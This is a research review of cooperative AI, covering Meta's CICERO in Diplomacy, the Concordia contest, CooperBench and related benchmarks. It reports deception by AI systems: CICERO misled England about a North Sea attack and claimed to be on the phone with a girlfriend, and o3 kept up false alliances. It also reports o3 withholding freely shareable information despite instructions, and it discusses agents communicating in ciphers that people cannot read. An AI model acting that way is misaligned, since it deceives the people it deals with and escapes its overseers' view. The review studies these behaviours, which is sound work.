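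*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest held at NeurIPS in 2024. The organisers kept the resident and visitor modes from Melting Pot, but much else changed.

| | Melting Pot contest, 2023 | Concordia contest, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams in the final evaluation | 23 | 25 |
| Games | 4 | 5 |
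| Unseen test scenarios | 51 | 14 |
| What teams submitted | Complete agents | Code that directs a fixed language model |
| What determines events | A program with fixed rules | A language model |
| What determines scores | Rewards written into the game | A scoring system based on a language model |

In the five games, friends with different tastes chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played small games such as the prisoner's dilemma. All the teams had to use Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, so that nobody could win by paying for a better one.

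The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Each skill that a scenario required, such as persuasion, negotiation or following a convention, lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

In a final round, the five best entries and the baseline played with one another. On the Elo rating, the system used for chess players, the entry that had ranked fourth came first and the previous leader came last, behind the baseline. Other ways of combining the results produced the same winner but put the previous leader fourth. How well an agent cooperates evidently depends a good deal on its partners, as Melting Pot's designers had argued.

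These results are weak evidence about what language models can do today. Gemma 2 was small and cheap even in 2024, and it sometimes produced text that had little to do with the game. Several teams also said that their agents did much better in the practice scenarios, so the teams may have tuned their agents too closely to those scenarios. The contest is more useful for showing how researchers might test cooperation in conversation than for showing how good AI systems are at it.

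### What changed when the agents could talk

Melting Pot left out language, which severely limits the study of bargaining. Its players can punish each other or leave some apples uneaten, but they can't propose a schedule for cleaning the river. Agents in Concordia can propose any arrangement they can describe, and the game master can work out the consequences even if no programmer foresaw them. The agents also start out knowing human customs, such as how to haggle, which learners in a grid of pixels would have to invent.

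The value of such behaviour is harder to judge. In one negotiation, a merchant called Maeve told a customer she had paid two coins for each of her bruised apples. She offered them for one and a half, then suggested one and a quarter. A language model wrote a favourable summary of her conduct, citing her flexibility and "cooperative intent". But she was either selling at a loss or deceiving the customer about what she had paid, and the summary mentions neither possibility.

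Melting Pot avoids this difficulty by making the rewards exact. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and the proportion of each they hold determines how they play. Suppose three-quarters of Row's tokens and half of Column's are cooperative. With the payoffs from the earlier table, Row gets 0.375 × 3 + 0.375 × 0 + 0.125 × 5 + 0.125 × 1 = 1.875, and Column gets 3.125. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same answer. Concordia's game master, however, might rule differently if the same action came up again, and a new version of the underlying model could change its rulings throughout. Researchers can reduce the problem by fixing the model and averaging over many games, but they still have to trust its rulings.

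The move to language models also made it harder to study how cooperation begins. If reinforcement learners in Clean Up start taking turns cleaning the river, they must have learned to do so in the game, because they started with no knowledge. A language model's training data already includes text about public goods and taking turns, so when it proposes a rota, researchers can't easily tell whether it worked out the solution or reproduced it from that text. The difference matters less to someone who wants to know how a finished product will behave.

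A few researchers have tried to get both advantages by putting language-model agents into the older kind of environment. In 2024, Mosquera and colleagues translated Melting Pot's observations into words for agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The agents were inclined to cooperate but not very good at it. In *Hypothetical Minds*, also from 2024, Cross and colleagues had a language model guess other players' strategies, check the guesses against what the players did, and plan accordingly. This method did better than reinforcement learning in several Melting Pot games.

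Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026), in *COOP²*, used two other game-like environments, MA-Crafter and CUBE. Their agents discuss plans in ordinary language, and a program checks whether the plans meet each task's requirements, such as having enough agents in the right place at the same time. If a plan looks likely to fail, the system opens a channel for the agents concerned to revise it. This improved their results but required more messages and decisions. The experiments restore exact measurement but not conflicting interests, because all the agents work for the same total score.

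### Are the older testbeds still in use?

The best evidence that language models displaced the older testbeds is that the contest's organisers switched to language models. Smith and colleagues say the field's interest has shifted the same way, but many of them also organised the contest, so their view isn't independent.

Reinforcement-learning researchers made the older environments much faster to use. DeepMind's experiments for Melting Pot 2.0 ran the games on ordinary processors and the learning on specialised chips. *marl-jax* (2023) let researchers train agents for Melting Pot with JAX, a programming library for fast computation on such chips. Other researchers rewrote the games themselves in JAX so that thousands of copies could run at once. Rutherford and colleagues released *JaxMARL*, which includes Hanabi and Overcooked, in 2023. In 2025 Guo and colleagues released *SocialJax*, a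 suite of sequential social dilemmas that includes versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. They reported training at least 50 times as fast as with a standard Melting Pot setup.

Researchers were also still correcting faults in the old games. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), Gessler and colleagues showed that agents often failed with new partners in Overcooked simply because they had never trained in the situations those partners created. Once training included such situations, agents that had trained separately could work together. The original game was therefore a poor test of deeper coordination problems. To test these better, the new version gives the cooks different information.

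Researchers who use Melting Pot don't always test what its designers intended. *CoDreamer* (2024) used four Melting Pot games to study communication between agents, but left out the test scenarios with unfamiliar players. It also gave every player the sum of all players' rewards, which turns any mixed-motive game into one of pure common interest. This was reasonable for a study of communication within a team, but a count of papers that use Melting Pot would include *CoDreamer* even though it didn't test how agents deal with strangers or conflicts of interest.

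The field's main contest moved to language models, and probably much of its attention did too. But researchers were still building and correcting reinforcement-learning testbeds in 2025, so "displaced" is too strong. The request for environments counts as sustained rather than reframed, because Concordia kept Melting Pot's central question of whether an agent can cooperate with strangers when their interests only partly agree.

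## What did Meta's CICERO show about cooperation?

Diplomacy is a board game about the European powers before the First World War. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and whoever controls 18 wins. Each turn, the players first talk privately in pairs, then submit secret orders that take effect simultaneously. Units of equal strength block each other, so taking a defended province requires support from a second unit, which can belong to another player. To grow, a player has to ask for help from people who may be planning to attack, and the rules don't require anyone to keep a promise.

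Dafoe and colleagues listed alliance politics among the mixed-motive subjects that AI researchers were starting to study, citing research on Diplomacy. They valued mixed-motive games because players face problems of trust and commitment. Diplomacy players also communicate in language, which Melting Pot lacked.

Diplomacy is a peculiar test of cooperation, though, because its seven players can't all gain. There are only 34 supply centres, so two allies prosper at the expense of the other five. This looks like collusion to the other five, but it would still count as cooperation under the 2020 agenda, which notes that a third player usually gives some pair a reason to work together, "if only against the third player". Winning at Diplomacy can show that an AI agent has the skills of a good ally, but not that it makes whole groups better off.

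### A language model attached to a planner

In November 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) presented CICERO, an AI agent from Meta that plays the full game, including the conversations. The paper cites a commentary by Dafoe and others on cooperative AI, but only in a list of works that use or discuss Diplomacy as a benchmark. The method builds on Meta's earlier research on games, so there is little sign that the 2020 agenda inspired it.

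A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote CICERO's messages. The researchers trained it on text from the internet and then on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. A model that only imitates such messages produces plausible chat unconnected to any plan, so the researchers paired each message with an "intent", a list of moves for the sender and the recipient that fits what the message says.

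Human players don't label their messages with intents, so a second model had to infer them. The moves players actually made would have been misleading labels, because some players promise support and then attack. A dialogue model trained on those labels could learn to write friendly promises when its intent was an attack. The researchers avoided this by training the second model only on situations in which players seemed truthful about their orders.

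During a game, a planner supplied the intents. For the current turn, an intent combined the move CICERO planned to make with whichever of its partner's likely moves would help CICERO most. Moves for later turns came from a model that imitated human players, so CICERO's messages about those turns were less closely tied to its planning.

### The pull towards human play

The planner's main task was to predict what the other six players would do. Imitating human games is a poor way to learn this, because a model can pick up accidental links between what people say and how they move. Self-play, which trains an agent against copies of itself, can teach the agent habits that partners can't follow, as happened in the game Overcooked. An earlier algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy did badly in games with several people.

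CICERO combined the two approaches with a method called piKL. It assumes that each player wants a high expected value but also stays close to what a human would do in that position. If τ(a) is the probability that a human would choose action a, and Q(a) is the expected value of that action, the predicted probability of a is proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

The number λ sets the strength of the pull towards human play. Suppose people choose the usual move 80 percent of the time and a stronger move 20 percent of the time.

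| Move | Human probability | Value | Prediction with λ = 1 | Prediction with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Stronger | 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

With λ at 1, the weights are 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 and 0.2 × e¹ ≈ 0.54, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.60 and 0.40. With λ at 0.2, the second weight grows to 0.2 × e⁵ ≈ 30, and the predicted probability of the stronger move rises to about 0.97. Because a move's value depends on what the other players do, the planner repeats the calculation for all players and averages the results.

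The model that estimates τ also takes the messages as input, so conversation affects these predictions. In one position, CICERO, playing France, had offered to end a fight with England, and the researchers compared how it would react to different replies. If England agreed, CICERO predicted an 85 percent chance that England would withdraw, and pulled back its fleet. If England refused to trust it, CICERO put the chance of an English attack at about 90 percent and used the fleet to attack. If England agreed but asked France to move two armies away as well, CICERO withdrew the fleet but kept the armies where they were, because moving them would have left it exposed.

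CICERO chose its own move by a different rule, taking the single move with the highest value of Q(a) + λ ln τ(a). The second term was meant to keep its moves consistent with its messages, because a promise raises the probability that the imitation model assigns to the promised move. But λ was only 0.003, so the term is tiny. Suppose that after a promise the model gives the promised move a probability of 99 percent and a betrayal 1 percent. Keeping the promise then scores 0.003 × ln 99 ≈ 0.014 higher on this term than betrayal. If winning the game is worth 1, CICERO would break the promise for any gain of more than 1.4 percent of a win.

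Finally, CICERO ran each message through several filters. One group of classifiers caught 83 percent of nonsense messages in a small test. Another filter caught 65 percent of messages that contradicted the intent. A third blocked messages that would hurt CICERO's prospects, such as one telling a neighbour which territory it was about to attack. CICERO could therefore leave a victim unsuspecting without writing anything false.

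### Forty games against people

From August to October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league that allowed five minutes for negotiation each turn. Meta didn't tell the 82 human opponents that they were playing with an AI. CICERO's average score was 25.8 percent, and theirs was 12.4 percent. An equal share among seven players is about 14 percent. CICERO ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. No message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed the AI, though one player voiced a suspicion after a game.

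This was a strong result, but a good planner can win many games with mediocre conversation. Meta had also built Diplodocus, which plays a version of Diplomacy with no talking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on CICERO, saw Diplodocus play Germany mainly as a naval power, although Germany is traditionally an army power. He used some of its ideas in his own games.

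### Did CICERO lie?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled the dialogue so that CICERO would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Zijlstra also says that CICERO generally would not lie about what it was doing, and that there was a good strategic reason for this. He is one of the paper's authors, so his account isn't independent.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read the game transcripts and called CICERO "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others for some purpose other than the truth, which doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. They describe several incidents:

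- Playing France, CICERO arranged with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea, and reported back to Germany once England was convinced.
- CICERO agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- After a technical fault had stopped CICERO for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. It replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

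The disagreement is partly about what honesty requires. Meta designed CICERO to send messages that matched its plan for the current turn when it wrote them. CICERO recalculated the plan after every message, so it could make an agreement that matched its plan and drop it minutes later. Breaking the agreement with England was consistent with this narrow kind of honesty, though few people would call an ally who did that honest.

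The North Sea incident is harder to defend, because CICERO had agreed to the attack before it offered protection. It may have been copying what a human in France's position would say, since an offer to help in case of invasion concerns later turns, and for those turns CICERO relied on a model of how people play. Either way, England ended up with a false belief, which is what counts under Park and colleagues' definition. CICERO's mention of a girlfriend was probably also an imitation of human chat, but it helped to hide that the player was an AI.

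These incidents show that CICERO deceived people, but not how often. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this over 24 games, with people in 69 of the seats and copies of CICERO in the other 99. The players were told in advance that they would face a bot. They entered their planned moves before each round of negotiation and marked every message they sent or received that they considered a lie.

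Copies of CICERO held 59 percent of the seats and won 20 of the 24 games, compared with about 14 expected by chance. With each of the seven powers, they also finished with more supply centres on average than the human players did.

The players suspected a lie in 14.4 percent of the messages they got from CICERO, compared with 7.1 percent of those from other people. Their suspicions were poor evidence of lying, since they correctly identified only five lies by other humans. But a program that compared promised moves with actual ones found that CICERO broke a commitment in 0.8 percent of its messages to humans, while humans did so in 1.2 percent of their messages to CICERO and 1.5 percent of those to each other.

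CICERO also wrote about twice as many messages per game as a human player, which lowers its rate per message. Counting all recipients, the program found 130 broken commitments by CICERO in 99 seats and 98 by humans in 69 seats. The difference almost disappears per game, at 1.3 for CICERO and 1.4 for a human.

About half of the broken commitments the program reported were false alarms, and it missed nearly three in ten of the real ones. It checked individual moves, so it couldn't detect the betrayal of a general promise of alliance, which may do more damage than a broken promise about one fleet. On this evidence, CICERO broke specific promises about as often as human players did in a game where lying is normal, so neither "largely honest" nor "an expert liar" describes it well.

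### What the conversations were worth

Because the players had entered their plans before talking, Wongkamjan and colleagues could see when somebody switched to a move another player had suggested. People adopted 21 percent of the suggestions from other people but only 11 percent of those from CICERO. The gap may partly reflect distrust of bots, because the players knew one was present and became good at recognising it. The result is also weak evidence of how persuasive later language models are, since they are far larger than CICERO's.

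In a separate experiment, seven copies of CICERO played 180 games against each other. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The messages were ordinary in some games, limited to information about moves in others, and random messages from old games in the rest. The most useful kind brought an average of 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, and the margin of error included zero. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia brought 2.8 more. Copies of the same planner can probably predict each other fairly well without talking, so this test may understate how much conversation helps among strangers. Even so, the result is a good reason to attribute most of CICERO's success to its planner.

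### Diplomacy after CICERO

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without any special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) converts the board into text, so any language model can negotiate and give orders in the full game. Larger models did best. The organisers of another series of games in 2025 reported that OpenAI's o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns before attacking, while Anthropic's Claude models sought peace even when this meant certain defeat. If such differences persist in further games, they probably reflect how each company trains its models, since neither company's models used a planner to determine when to betray.

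*DipLLM* (2025) trained a language model for the version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk. The model scored 23 percent on average in games where it played one power and copies of another AI system played the other six. CICERO was among the opponents, but all the systems played without the search that normally strengthens their planning. Both projects tested AI systems against one another, so they don't show how well a current model would negotiate with experienced human players.

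A separate paper, *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), tried to fix the game by letting players invest in the welfare of their own country instead of in conquest, so all seven can do well at once. It cites the 2020 agenda for its goal of measuring AI agents' cooperative capabilities, which is clearer evidence of the agenda's influence than anything in the CICERO paper.

### CICERO and the four capabilities

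Among the four groups of capabilities in the 2020 agenda, CICERO was strongest in understanding. It predicted individual players' moves from what they had said and what would benefit them, and it acted on those predictions well enough to beat most of those players. But it considered only how a conversation would affect the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

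CICERO could work out detailed joint plans in English with strangers, which was new for an AI agent in a mixed-motive game. It did less well on the harder problem in the 2020 agenda, which was how to be believed when the other side knows you have reasons to lie. Players who knew a bot was present suspected CICERO's messages twice as often as human ones, although it broke its specific promises no more often than people did.

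CICERO made no progress on commitment. It had no way to bind itself to its promises, and its planner gave them very little weight. It also gave other players little reason to keep their promises to it. Players marked about 5 percent of their messages to CICERO as lies (273 messages), compared with about 2 percent of their messages to humans (45 messages). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to CICERO more because they believed it held no grudges.

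CICERO did not address institutions, since it played by fixed rules that it could not change. A rival project at DeepMind came closer to this part of the agenda. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) built agents that negotiate agreements about their moves. Three of the paper's eight authors had also worked on the 2020 agenda. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) report in a summary of the results, *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, that punishing broken promises helped to keep the agents honest. Unlike CICERO, though, these agents did not have to win over human players in ordinary language.

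## Have AI systems become better at understanding and communicating with partners?

CICERO could predict its partners and talk to them, but only in one board game. In the 2020 Cooperative AI agenda, Dafoe and colleagues called for general versions of these skills and divided them into eight problems, the first four under understanding and the rest under communication.

| Problem | What the agenda asked for | Grade |
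|---|---|---|
| The world | Learning facts from what others do, and AI advisers that help people foresee the results of their actions | Absorbed |
| Behaviour | Predicting how others will act | Sustained |
| Preferences | Learning what others want, even if they have reasons to hide it | Absorbed |
| Recursive beliefs | Reasoning about what others believe about one's own beliefs | Reframed |
| Common ground | Building up shared meanings, among machines and between machines and people | Reframed |
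| Bandwidth and latency | Communicating when messages must be short or arrive late | Reframed |
| Teaching | Passing on skills and learning from a teacher | Absorbed |
| Mixed motives | Communicating honestly with someone who could gain by lying | Sustained |

Language models became better at foreseeing the results of actions mainly because developers improved the models' general reasoning. Alignment researchers worked on getting machines to learn people's preferences, but mostly the preferences of people who want the machine to understand them. Developers now often train a small model on the output of a larger one, so teaching between machines has become routine.

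Dafoe and colleagues also hoped that people would learn from superhuman programs such as AlphaZero, which plays chess. In 2023, Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero's network and showed positions illustrating them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters then did better on similar positions, though four players are too few to say how well such teaching works.

Researchers continued to study mixed motives in Diplomacy and the Concordia contest, but most of the newer evidence on how well AI systems understand and communicate with partners comes from settings where everyone wants the same thing. The agenda described these settings as the easiest case for communication.

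### Why it helps to know what a partner wants

The agenda's example of two researchers choosing a problem to work on is a one-sided assurance game. Cooperating means choosing the problem that Column prefers. Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row defects | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Let p be the probability Row assigns to Column defecting. Cooperating gives Row an expected payoff of (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−0.1) = 1 − 1.1p, and defecting gives p. Row therefore does better by cooperating only if p is below 1/2.1, or about 0.48.

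If Row knows nothing about Column and puts p at one half, it expects 0.45 from cooperating and 0.5 from defecting, so it defects. Column cooperates, because that gives it a higher payoff whatever Row does. Row then gets 0 and Column gets 0.5. If Row knew Column's payoffs, it would put p at zero and cooperate, and each would get 1.

Column's preferences determine what Column will do in this game, but in many games preferences aren't enough, because several outcomes would suit both players equally well and the players have to pick the same one.

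### Playing with a stranger

Zero-shot coordination means playing well with a new partner without any practice together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), which the agenda cites, illustrates the difficulty with a simple game. Two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

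An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine levers and always gets 1 with that copy. A separately trained agent has probably settled on a different lever, so two such agents match one time in nine and average 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one that agents can single out without having trained together, so both should pull it and get 0.9.

Other-Play trains agents to find choices like this. During training, it randomly relabels whatever is interchangeable in the partner's version of the game, such as the colours of the cards in Hanabi, so that conventions that depend on a particular colour stop working. Ordinary agents scored about 24 out of 25 in Hanabi with copies of themselves, but less than 3 with agents trained separately by the same method. Other-Play raised the score with separately trained agents to about 15, and to about 22 when combined with another training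 aid. Somebody must specify in advance what is interchangeable, which is much harder to do for an office than for a pack of cards.

Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains many agents separately and keeps copies of each from early, middle and late in training. A new agent then learns to work with all these copies. The early copies play badly, which prepares the new agent for clumsy partners. In Overcooked, people scored higher with this agent than with agents trained by the usual methods, and they preferred it as a partner. Two of the researchers, Kevin McKee and Edward Hughes, had also worked on the 2020 agenda.

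In 2025, Forkel and Foerster found in *Entropy Is All You Need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi* that a standard learning method, with slightly more randomness in training, beat the specialised methods when separately trained agents played together. As in Overcooked, a lack of variety in training explained part of what had looked like a deep coordination problem.

### What does a theory-of-mind test measure?

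Predicting what a partner will do often requires knowing what they believe, including what they believe about you. Dafoe and colleagues cite evidence that people can follow at least seven levels of such beliefs about beliefs, but warn that more levels aren't always better. For example, if two people know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, both will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. If both can follow this reasoning all the way, and each knows the other can, they defect from the start. They can still end up cooperating if they follow it for only a few levels.

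Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about someone who has a false belief. In 2024 Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75 percent of such tasks, about as many as six-year-olds did in earlier studies.

Ullman had already shown in 2023 that an earlier model's success was fragile. In one story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered that she would believe the label.

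Researchers disagree about whether a right answer shows an ability or just familiarity with similar stories, so some have looked at what models do with the answer. *SimpleToM* (Gu et al., 2024) used stories such as one about a shopper who picks up a can of crisps without knowing they are mouldy. GPT-4o almost always recognised that the person was unaware of the problem, but it correctly predicted what the person would do only about half the time.

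In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025), Riemer and colleagues drew the distinction more generally, between predicting what a partner will do (literal theory of mind) and adapting to that partner (functional theory of mind). The open models they tested could predict a partner's actions well and still choose poor replies, even when the partner's strategy was very simple.

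Cooperation requires functional theory of mind, the ability to use what one knows about a partner. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites three theory-of-mind benchmarks, the latest from 2025, on which models fell well short of people. Its own experiment tests how well agents use such knowledge.

### Two programmers who can't see each other's work

In each CooperBench task, two agents get separate copies of the same program, and each must add a different feature. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same parts of the code. The agents can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's copy. The evaluation then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent also attempts both features. The 652 tasks come from 12 software libraries.

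| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

With the two best models, a pair of agents succeeded a little over 40 percent less often than one agent with the same workload. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, adding more agents lowered the success rate from 69 percent with two agents to 47 percent with three and 30 percent with four.

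The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, with almost no effect on success. GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9 percent of the tasks whether or not they could communicate. The messages reduced clashes between edits, because the agents agreed on who would change which lines. The agents were worse at agreeing on what the code should do.

In one case, an agent was adding an option that made a program distinguish "CA" from "ca". The agent and its partner exchanged ten messages with more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The option was supposed to be off by default, but the partner reported it as on, and neither agent caught the mistake.

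Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42 percent, an agent had received its partner's plans but acted as if the partner's work didn't exist, which looks like a failure of functional theory of mind. Another 32 percent came from promises that the agents broke or that nobody could check, and 26 percent from poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

The rules are stricter than those of most workplaces, where programmers can usually look at each other's code and test it together before they finish. In *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, Myers describes similar remedies for agents, including screen sharing and regular checks on how well their code fits together. Khatua and colleagues didn't test human pairs under the same restrictions, so the experiment doesn't show how much better people would do.

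Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, had the same trouble under the original rules. *Relic* (2026) reports that a single agent solved 26 of 47 tasks, while an ordinary pair solved only 13. A pair that used *Relic*'s method of organising the work solved 28. The difference between 28 and 26 is too small to mean much, but the rise from 13 to 28 suggests that a better procedure can remove most of the handicap of working in pairs without a better model.

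*Relic* also excluded broken tasks from the full benchmark, which left 469. The broken tasks may have lowered the original scores, but they would have done so for single agents as well as pairs, so they probably don't explain the gap.

In *TeamBench* (2026), each agent on a team has a separate role and workspace. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded 37.8 percent of the time as a team and 35.6 percent alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points from working in a team, while GPT-5.4 Mini lost 4. Models with low solo scores tended to gain the most. Some of that pattern may be chance, because a model that happened to score low alone will seem to benefit from teammates. Even so, the results are evidence against a general rule that agents do worse together. The best models seem to do about as well in a well-organised team as they do alone.

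### Withholding help that costs nothing

Agents in CooperBench may fail because programming with a partner is difficult. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes that difficulty. Ten agents running the same model play for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public list shows who holds what. Agents can ask for any piece, and the holder can send a copy for free. All agents are instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

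The best policy is to ask for everything you need, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A task takes two rounds this way, so the group can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200. A simple program that followed the policy finished 204.

Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time to separate incompetence from unwillingness. The model mainly had to decide what to send when requests were automatic, and only had to ask and submit when replies were automatic. The table gives finished tasks as a percentage of the program's 204.

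| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when it no longer had to ask for information, so its main problem was competence. OpenAI's o3, by contrast, could do its own tasks almost perfectly if others' replies were guaranteed, but it often failed to send what others needed. In its written reasoning, it treated information as something to trade, although it lost nothing by sending a copy. Yadav and colleagues found explicit plans to withhold or bargain in 39 percent of o3's recorded thoughts and in none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

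The case against o3-mini is weaker. In normal play it answered 95 percent of requests and finished half of the possible tasks, which an unwilling agent would not have done. The automatic version requests every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have failed to keep up. The data also don't fully support the paper's title. The correlation between general ability and success was 0.16, which is close to zero, and eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship in either direction.

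Simple remedies worked surprisingly well. Paying the sender a tenth of a task's value for each piece sent raised o3 from 17 to about 49 percent of perfect play, which suggests that o3 had been taking its own revenue into account despite its instructions. Spelling out the best policy raised GPT-5-mini from 39 to about 77 percent. Hiding the other agents' revenue, along with some other records, helped most models, but it made Claude Sonnet 4 about 15 percent less productive, perhaps because it had used this information to keep track of the group.

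It is unclear whether newer models would do better in this game. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports a different test, in which agents had a shared memory but were not told to coordinate through it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 coordinated this way in all 50 of their trials. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 2 of 50 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none of 50, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in all 40. The two Claude models ran with different effort settings, but general ability again looks like a poor predictor of coordination.

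The companies' ranking also changed. The best models in the game of free information came from Google and Anthropic, and o3 was near the bottom. One test is therefore not enough to call any company's models cooperative. Unprompted coordination also isn't always welcome, as with the message boards in the OpenAI incident.

### From invented languages to English

In 2020, getting machines to share a language was itself a research problem. In a typical experiment on emergent communication, one agent sees an object and sends a few symbols that have no meaning at first. A second agent has to pick out the object, and both earn a reward if it succeeds, so the two gradually develop a code.

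Dafoe and colleagues noted that these codes usually lacked two features of human language. They weren't compositional, so the signals for "red square" and "red circle" might have nothing in common. They also didn't follow Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and most are rare. Machines could use such codes with each other, but people would find them hard to learn.

Few developers need such codes now that agents can write in English. Researchers still study them, partly to understand how human language might have evolved. Applied researchers now ask whether two agents that use the same words mean the same thing by them. The programmers with the wrong default setting, for example, had little shared understanding despite using the same vocabulary.

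In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Lowe and colleagues showed that an agent's messages can be related to its actions without influencing the listener. Researchers should therefore change or remove the messages and see whether behaviour changes. Khatua and colleagues did this and found that their agents' conversations had little effect, although someone who read only the transcripts might have concluded that the agents were coordinating well.

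Latency, or delay in communication, also has a different cause now. The agenda's example is a Mars rover that has to steer itself because instructions take 3 to 23 minutes to arrive. Messages between language models arrive almost at once, but writing them and waiting for another model to finish reasoning take time.

Yang and colleagues measured how communication affected performance in MA-Crafter, where agents gather resources and make tools within a time limit. Three GPT-5.4 agents that did not communicate scored 809 on average. They scored 267 with a leader to coordinate them, and 182 when they discussed each plan in turn. Scores varied widely across the five runs in each condition.

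Lost time explains only part of the drop, because the team with a leader completed 68 steps instead of 100 but also scored half as much per step. In the groups that took turns to speak, later agents tended to follow earlier ones and were slower to move on to more valuable resources. Weaker models sometimes gained from having a leader. Six GPT-5.4-mini agents scored 142 with a leader and 87 without, perhaps because their own plans were worse.

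Talking takes time and computation, which gives developers a reason to look for something faster or richer than words. When a language model picks a word, it discards the information it had computed about the alternatives. In *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (2023), Pham and colleagues let models debate by exchanging numerical mixtures of possible words, which improved their answers slightly. If developers adopted such methods widely, people could no longer simply read what agents tell one another. They would again face the translation problem that Critch and Krueger described in Direction 14, but with far more capable agents.

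## Has anyone built commitments and institutions for AI agents?

Two agents that understand each other perfectly can still fail to cooperate because neither can rely on the other to keep its word. Dafoe and colleagues call this a commitment problem and illustrate it with the prisoner's dilemma.

The agenda classifies commitments in two ways. A unilateral commitment needs only one party, while a multilateral one, such as a legal contract, takes effect when several parties consent. An unconditional commitment holds whatever happens, while a conditional one depends on events or what others do. A general who burns his boats so that his army cannot retreat makes a unilateral, unconditional commitment. "I will cooperate if and only if you do" is unilateral and conditional. It solves the prisoner's dilemma, but it is harder to construct because the player has to bind itself to more complicated behaviour.

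Dafoe and colleagues name four kinds of device that can make a commitment credible:

- Reputation serves as collateral, because an agent that cheats today loses future partners.
- Delegation hands the decision to a trusted third party or central authority.
- Contracts attach payments or penalties to actions, and a court or a computer program carries them out.
- Hardware can make a promise or a record hard to tamper with. For example, secure recordings from a self-driving car's sensors could settle who caused an accident.

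### Programs that read each other

Program equilibrium, which Critch and Krueger hoped to use for Direction 29, is a strong form of conditional commitment. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004. Each player chooses a program that reads the other's code before it acts, and neither player gains by switching programs.

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs, two CliqueBots get 3 each. If Row submits anything else, Column's CliqueBot defects and Row gets at most 1, so Row has no reason to switch. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

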